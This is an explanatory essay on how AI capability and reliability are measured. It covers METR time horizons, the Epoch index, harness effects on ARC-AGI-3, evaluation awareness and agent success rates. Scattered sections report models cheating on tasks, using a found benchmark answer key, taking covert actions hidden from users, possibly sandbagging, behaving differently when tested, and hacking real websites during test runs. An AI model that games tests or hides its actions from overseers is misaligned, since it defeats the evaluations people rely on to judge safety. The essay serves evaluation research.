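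None of the three treatments isolates capability. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. It also mixes capability with propensity, since a model with the same skills that cheated less would get a longer horizon. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because it credits the model with a week of programming when it only found the answer, although finding a hidden answer is itself a skill that worries people who run secure systems.

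METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is reasonable as a stopgap, but much of the test's purpose was to find out whether the new model had departed from the trend, and the trend itself is weak evidence about that.

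### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Witkin and Marcus would object to METR's scale even if METR had unlimited long tasks and no model ever cheated. Witkin objects mainly because of how METR chose its tasks and human testers, and Marcus because he doubts that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty at all.

Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are too unlike real work. METR's original paper had already listed five differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and the surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them. METR also rated its tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy". No model in the paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

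METR's paper lists caveats that serve as its reply, and Witkin quotes them and gives METR credit for them. The caveats are accurate, but most people who saw the chart never read them. On the other hand, the 30% figure is from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of under two hours. It was a good reason to doubt that those models could replace programmers, but it is little evidence about models released since.

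Witkin considers the human testers a worse problem. METR found them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and about three people per task from the same circle can't represent software engineers in general. METR also paid them $50–$100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. If they worked slowly, their recorded times are too long, which overstates the models' horizons.

The pay included bonuses for succeeding and for finishing a task fastest, which worked in the opposite direction. Using only successful attempts may also have made the times too short, because people who would have taken very long were more likely to give up. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

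If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the formula would give horizons that are twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. So Witkin's argument is strong against the claim that a model has a horizon of 12 hours and weaker against the claim that horizons double every few months. An error distorts the trend only if it changes with the length of the task. This could easily happen, since METR's times for short tasks are mostly measurements and those for long tasks are more often guesses.

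Witkin also found signs of contamination. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Models may have memorised some of these, which would raise their success rates more at some task lengths than at others.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the tasks themselves. One task, writing software that matches payments across currencies and time zones without duplicating any, took experts nearly 24 hours on average. But Marcus and Davis object that the time a task takes people depends on too many things for it to be a measure of difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer, and longer again if the alphabet is unfamiliar. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on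 "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years, so songwriting has no obvious place on the scale.

Marcus and Davis conclude that GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is arbitrary. Someone could probably assemble two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one that takes people an average of 30 seconds per task and another that takes them 20 minutes per task, and GPT-4 would get half of each set right.

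They also describe how METR justifies using human time. Language models do worse on messy tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information, and METR treats the time a task takes people as a rough measure of messiness. Marcus and Davis reply that counting words is not messy, yet a passage of only a dozen words confused early versions of GPT.

A time horizon describes how a model does on a particular set of tasks, so a 12-hour horizon in software implies nothing about songwriting or law. Within the set, the method requires tasks that take people longer to be harder for models on average, but not in every case. This seems to be true for software and AI research. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents fell from 46% on research tasks of two to four hours to 35% on those of four to eight. But the kind of work can matter more than its length. The gap in success rates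 between monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves models to users was much larger than that drop.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the chart that addresses some of these complaints. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The human times for these long tasks are estimates, so more of the scale now depends on judgment.

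*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates were closer to four months. A 3.6-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with 8 for a four-month doubling time.

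METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and that AI would have to do well to automate AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs.

Press accounts of the second task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. One possible explanation is that an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. Whichever account is closest, models went from clearly below the bar to somewhere near it in a year, which is fast progress,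 though they are still weak at this task.

METR can't yet turn such results into a trend line like the one for software. People must grade each answer and may disagree, and a grade such as "borderline" has no obvious equivalent in hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines AI models' scores on 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The main difficulty is that a score of 70% might come from a good student who took a hard exam or a weak student who took an easy one. Item response theory distinguishes these cases using the results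 of students who took more than one exam.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used this formula, with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope. METR sets the difficulty of each task in advance, based on how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch has to infer C, D and α together from the models' scores.

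Overlaps between the models make this possible. Suppose an older model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one. A newer model scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every slope is 0.1, and place the older model at 130. Then:

- The older model got 50% on the medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130.
- It got 88% on the easy one. Since σ(2) = 0.88, the easy benchmark is 20 points lower, at 110.
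- The newer model got 73% on the medium benchmark. Since σ(1) = 0.73, the newer model is 10 points higher, at 140.
- It got 27% on the hard one. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, the hard benchmark is another 10 points higher, at 150.

The older model was never tested on the hard benchmark, but the scale predicts that it would score σ(−2), or 12%. If the two models had no benchmark in common, nobody could make this prediction.

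Real scores never fit so neatly, so Epoch uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for every quantity. The published ECI is the average of that range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Each benchmark has its own amount of noise, so those with erratic scores count for less. Epoch also adjusts for lucky guesses, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. For example, a score of 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options becomes zero. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how far a model is from a benchmark's level.

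### What a point means

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are as arbitrary as the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C.

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", but it can be used to predict benchmark scores. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A 10-point increase therefore doesn't raise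 scores by a fixed amount, but on any one benchmark it always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which is a little over two for WeirdML and about eight for ARC-AGI.

Epoch's approach avoids Marcus's objection to METR's, because word counting ranks as difficult on Epoch's scale only if models do badly at it. But the ECI isn't measured in a unit that people use outside AI. Someone who hears that a model can do a week of programming has at least a rough idea of what that involves, while a score of 160 means nothing to someone who has never seen the scale. People therefore convert between the two scales, and Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The match between the scales is not fully independent evidence for either, since METR's time horizons are among the results used to calculate the ECI.

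Faults in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, including any contamination they share. Developers report some of the scores themselves, including some on GSM8K. Like METR's suite, the index needs a steady supply of harder tests, because once a model scores near 100% on every test, the index can't put an upper limit on its capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the scale to forecast progress and detect sudden accelerations. This is more demanding than ranking models, because measuring speed requires the distances between models to be right, not just their order. Those distances depend on the choice of the logistic curve, and with a differently shaped curve the same scores could show acceleration instead of steady progress. The same caution applies to METR's conclusion, after its study of Anthropic, that progress there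 had become roughly twice as fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this conclusion was based on scores on well-specified tests.

### One ability or many?

A formula with one capability per model will produce one number per model, whether or not a single ability exists. The best evidence that the number reflects a single ability is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and at answering questions about law. If scores didn't rise together, the ECI would predict scores on individual benchmarks badly.

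Still, Kearns's work on model size suggests that scores can rise together without a common ability. Larger and more expensive models have usually had more training of every kind, so they would do better at everything even if each skill were separate.

An average can also hide large differences. Suppose two models have the same index, and a programming benchmark and a chemistry benchmark are both exactly at that level of difficulty. The index predicts that each model will score 50% on each benchmark. But say one model is 10 points better than its index at programming and 10 points worse at chemistry, and the other has the opposite profile. With a slope of 0.1, each will score 73% on its strong subject and 27% on its weak one. The predicted average is correct for both models, but every individual prediction is wrong by 23 percentage points.

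Psychologists have a remedy for this, which gives each model several abilities instead of one. For two abilities, the formula becomes:

expected score = σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − d)

Each benchmark now has two slopes, which determine how much it depends on each ability, and an overall difficulty, d. This version can represent a model that is good at programming and poor at chemistry. But estimating it takes many more scores, and it no longer produces a simple ranking, because one model can be ahead in one ability and behind in the other. The abilities are also estimated without labels, so someone has to decide what each one is by looking at which benchmarks depend on it.

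The most important unevenness at present may be between work that a computer can check and work that it can't. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where a good choice may take months to recognise. Benchmarks also favour checkable tasks, so both scales probably rise faster than ability across all kinds of work. Naam compares the scales with data from inside AI companies and finds a very large gap.

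Models therefore have something like a general level of ability, but it is an average over the kinds of task people have chosen to test. It can be useful as an early warning: if a new model is 10 points above its predecessor, its developer should expect it to be better at most things, including dangerous ones, and test it more thoroughly before release. The index can't replace those tests, because the two invented models with the same index differ widely in chemistry, and only one of them may be able to help someone make a poison.

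## How much does a score depend on the conditions of the test?

A chemistry test could show which of those two invented models is better at chemistry, but each score would also depend on how the testers set the model up. The same model can get very different scores with different instructions, software and amounts of computation. It may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

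### A score is a lower bound

Capability refers to the most favourable conditions, but testers can try only a few sets of conditions and may miss the best one. So, leaving aside luck and faults in the test:

score in the test ≤ score under the best conditions

This makes a success more informative than a failure. Repairing a software fault with one harness shows that a model can repair that fault, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers set it up badly. Researchers call the difference between the two sides of the formula the elicitation gap. The formula does not hold when a test gives credit for something other than the ability, such as memorised answers or the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

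Elicitation narrows the gap between a model's score and its capability, and the easiest first step is to reword the prompt. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions. Sycophancy is a propensity, but wording can also affect capability scores, because a model that misreads its instructions will fail at tasks it is able to do.

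Tools help a model with tasks it does badly on its own. For example, a calculator helps with long multiplication. Further training can teach a model to use a particular tool, or make it less likely to refuse questions it could answer. Testers can also use more computation by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts.

Small mistakes in a test's set-up can add up to a large underestimate of a model's capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10%, only 39% remains (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). They note that this assumes the settings are independent, but in practice a good choice of one can partly make up for a bad choice of another.

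A developer may also have only a few weeks to test a model before release, while users can go on finding better prompts and tools for years.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

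*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day.

The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

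ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, and it cost less (about $19,000 compared with $26,000). On the Standard harness, more reasoning effort usually raised the score, but low effort did worse than none.

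OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the interface the post recommends, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

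ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same simple interface, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% figure better shows what Astra can do for a customer who uses OpenAI's own features. It is also better for judging danger, since someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to choose a harness that limits it. Even 99.9% is only a lower bound on ability, because the test has almost no room for a higher score.

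The Standard harness is not perfectly neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so losing it may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. ARC Prize argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. It is reasonable to test that ability, but this is a narrower question than whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

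Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

### Old models in new papers

ARC Prize labels its results by harness, but academic papers often leave out this kind of detail. Many also test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a scholarly database for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303, of which 18,574 evaluated a model and met their other criteria. Their audit covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

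For 12,668 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Some of it came from testing old models, and some from testing a cheaper model when its maker offered a better one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

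The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text stated when the testing took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful to test recent models, or the estimated dates may be too late. The typical paper still tested models that were behind the best, but the gap may be smaller than the headline figure.

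The missing details about set-up are harder to correct for. Users can turn reasoning on or off in many recent models, but only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, stated whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study of GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

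Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. Some failures would probably remain, but readers can't know which ones if they can't tell which model a paper tested, when, or with what tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting these details.

### Detecting evaluation awareness

Better set-ups and fuller reporting do not help if a model acts differently because it recognises a test. This evaluation awareness is a particular problem for tests of propensity, which measure how a model tends to behave. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and then behave badly in use.

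The simplest way to detect whether a model is aware of being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, did this for hazardous tasks. Models suspected a test in 19% of episodes where they gave a single response and in 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot continuously and received feedback. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

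A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer compared remarks about testing in its evaluations with those in ordinary use, but warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, not always put into words.

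Researchers therefore also look inside the network for signs that a model recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In a separate alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that unspoken recognition is much more common than spoken. This is plausible, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much more common it is.

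Finding that a model suspects it is being tested does not show that the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other episodes. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests.

Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked 20 models about starting wars, with and without telling them that their alignment was being tested. All 20 were less willing to start a war when told. For nine of them, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Most tests contain much weaker cues than an explicit statement, so a model's own suspicion that it is being tested could have a smaller effect.

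OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, suppressed models' reasoning about being in a test and found that the models took more covert actions, meaning actions they hid from the people they were working for. The models took fewer when the researchers added such reasoning. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation in *SayDo* that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is.

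### Awareness can also make a model look worse

A model that recognises a test still has to guess what the testers want. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that the environment was simulated and that refusing might be correct, but it guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may also take a harmful action because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no real harm. The test then overstates how often the model would misbehave in reality. A test may instead understate this if the model recognises it as a test of alignment.

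*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) studies a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons, outside the story of the task, about how someone will grade or monitor its behaviour. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and it can be wrong about what earns a good grade. During part of o3's training that aimed only to improve its capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model showed explicit awareness of the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Developers may therefore produce this awareness without intending to.

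OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. OpenAI's experiments suggest that how a model interprets the test's purpose helps explain the difference. For example, a model might treat a warning in an artificial task as an obstacle it is supposed to get around.

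Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. But a developer can't assume that the failure rate in use will match the rate in the test, or even that the difference will always go in the same direction.

Capability scores can also be misleading. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like benchmark questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, and then found and used the answer key. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test.

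### From test behaviour to real behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference between the two settings as the Evaluation Differential:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

P is the rate of some behaviour, measured on the same tasks under test-like conditions and under conditions close to ordinary use. In one invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer wants the rate in use to be at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then ED, the test's effect on the rate, is −0.20. The estimated rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%, which exceeds the developer's limit even though the test result was below it.

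An average score can hide how much a model's behavior depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose one model misbehaves every time under test-like conditions and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If an evaluator samples the two conditions equally but reports only the average, both models get 50%. The evaluator has to report the conditions separately to tell the models apart, because running the test more often would still give both the same average.

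Some conclusions hold even when ED, the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use, is large. If a model wrote a working program in a test, it can write that program, even if it knew it was being tested. An estimate of how often it does something is less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false even when the test supports it. For some tasks, nobody can calculate ED because the task has no counterpart in ordinary use.

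Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the company's claim that awareness of being tested only partially undermines alignment assessments. He argues that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned.

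His objection is strong, because a model whose usual behaviour would fail a test has the most reason to behave differently during one. Good results from a model that recognises tests are therefore weakest as evidence in the cases developers most need to rule out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

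### Making tests more like ordinary use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. OpenAI goes further with deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

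Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models to simulate real use. In the simulation, the rate at which the models identified a conversation as a test was much closer to the rate in real use than it was in traditional tests. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The simulation was also compared with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the types of banned content that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

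The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. It also predicted that one kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences can also let a model recognise that it is in a simulation, and newer models may recognise simulations that older ones did not.

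Tests can also miss rare harms. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more. A kind of misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30 times in every million replies.

### Evidence from real use and from inside the network

Watching a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, and Anthropic wants safety arguments that do not depend entirely on realistic tests. But developers get evidence from real use only after people have started using the model, which is late if its first serious failure could be a disaster. They can start with limited internal use, though their staff's work may not resemble what customers do. OpenAI adds that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action can prevent anyone from learning what the model would have done next.

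Monitoring can also fail because nobody looks at the right records in time. thezvi points out that Anthropic unintentionally gave models internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the models hacked real websites in three of them. The company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

User conversations are private, and OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share them with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues tried their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative forecasts. Outsiders can use such data to check a company's claims, although people who share their chats may not be typical users.

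Checks on a model's internal representations can show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Researchers can also change those representations during a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study by Hua and colleagues in which such changes reduced test-aware behaviour and made a model's outputs more like those in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves more after such a change, the original test probably made it look too safe. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have missed part of what the model uses to recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness may be several partly related processes, in which case no single internal signal could rule it out.

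## How reliable is a system at tasks it is able to do?

A model that has written a working program once is able to write it, but its users also need to know how often it will succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be excellent or useless, depending on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it.

### One success in ten, or ten in ten

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With p for that chance and k for the number of attempts:

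P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

If a system has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or 99.99999999%. Its chance of succeeding all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of success in all k attempts pass^k.

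A programmer with good automatic tests can run the agent ten times and keep an attempt that works, so pass@10 is the relevant measure for her. A travel company that uses the agent to book flights for ten customers needs all ten bookings to be correct, and it can't undo a wrong ticket just by trying again. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, it needs an agent that gets each booking right about 99% of the time.

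Someone who wants to misuse a model can often keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, provided that failures have little consequence for the attacker and nobody intervenes.

These calculations assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. But a 90% average could also come from an agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. If a tester picks one of those tasks at random and runs it ten times, the chance of ten successes is 90%, and so is the chance of at least one. This agent is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish this agent from one with a 90% chance of success on every task.

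### A half-life for AI agents

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of METR's results: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take to do the task. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the human time for a task, then:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

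The chance of success is one half when t equals h, and one quarter when t is twice h. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the web version of the paper, compares this to radioactive decay, in which an atom's chance of decaying in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. One reason to expect this pattern is that a task may consist of many steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt.

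In this model, the 50% horizon h determines every other horizon. The success rate is 80% when 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit Ord's formula. On its original task suite, METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 289 minutes, or about 93 minutes, which is more than three times METR's estimate.

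Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate as his default assumption, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He was persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^s)

When s is 1, this is Ord's original model. When s is below 1, the risk of failure is highest early in a task and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, these values lead to very different predictions:

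| Assumption | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure (s = 1) | 93 minutes |
| Typical AI agent (s = 0.6) | 44 minutes |
| People (s = 0.37) | 14 minutes |

A declining risk explains much of the gap, but 44 minutes is still well above 27. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's value of s to be closer to people's, which would have closed the remaining gap, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord finds this puzzling and suggests that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

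The 27 minutes is an estimate from METR's fitted logistic curve. If a model fails a few short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, the curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon but can leave the 50% horizon almost unchanged.

The risk can also appear to decline even when it is constant within each kind of task. Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of one hour. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours, and Ord's original formula would put its 80% horizon at 58 minutes. The true figure is 40 minutes, because the agent often fails even quite short tasks of the unsuitable kind. Most successes on long tasks are of the suitable kind, so the success rate falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

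For much useful work, even 80% reliability is far too low. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes if its risk of failure were constant, and 15 seconds if s = 0.6. Hamilton also compared the Weibull formula with METR's logistic one, which fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull formula because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Measuring one precisely would take many repeated runs on short tasks, and METR has mostly been adding long tasks.

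### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR's tasks all have a clear goal and a way of checking the result. OpenAI has published success rates for messier tasks, which its own researchers gave to coding agents. It explained its method in September 2026. An AI classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

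The November report has an updated method and more detail. OpenAI reports that, between March and October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Excluding successes that needed human help matters because, in the September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

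The rates vary enormously with the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT gives two that fill out OpenAI's own summary, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
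| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Broad categories hide some of the variation in reliability between tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, its average is 52% when researchers assign equal numbers of each. The average rises to about 66% if three-quarters of the tasks are monitoring, even though the agent is no better at either kind. A change in tasks could also make the average understate the agent's improvement, since people tend to try harder requests as agents improve.

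The classifier is another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers deliberately, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. He also cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. If OpenAI's classifier recognised every success but accepted one failure in ten, the reported 46% would mean a true rate of 40%, and the reported 23% would mean 14%. This kind of error would make agents look better than they are, but it couldn't account for the rise.

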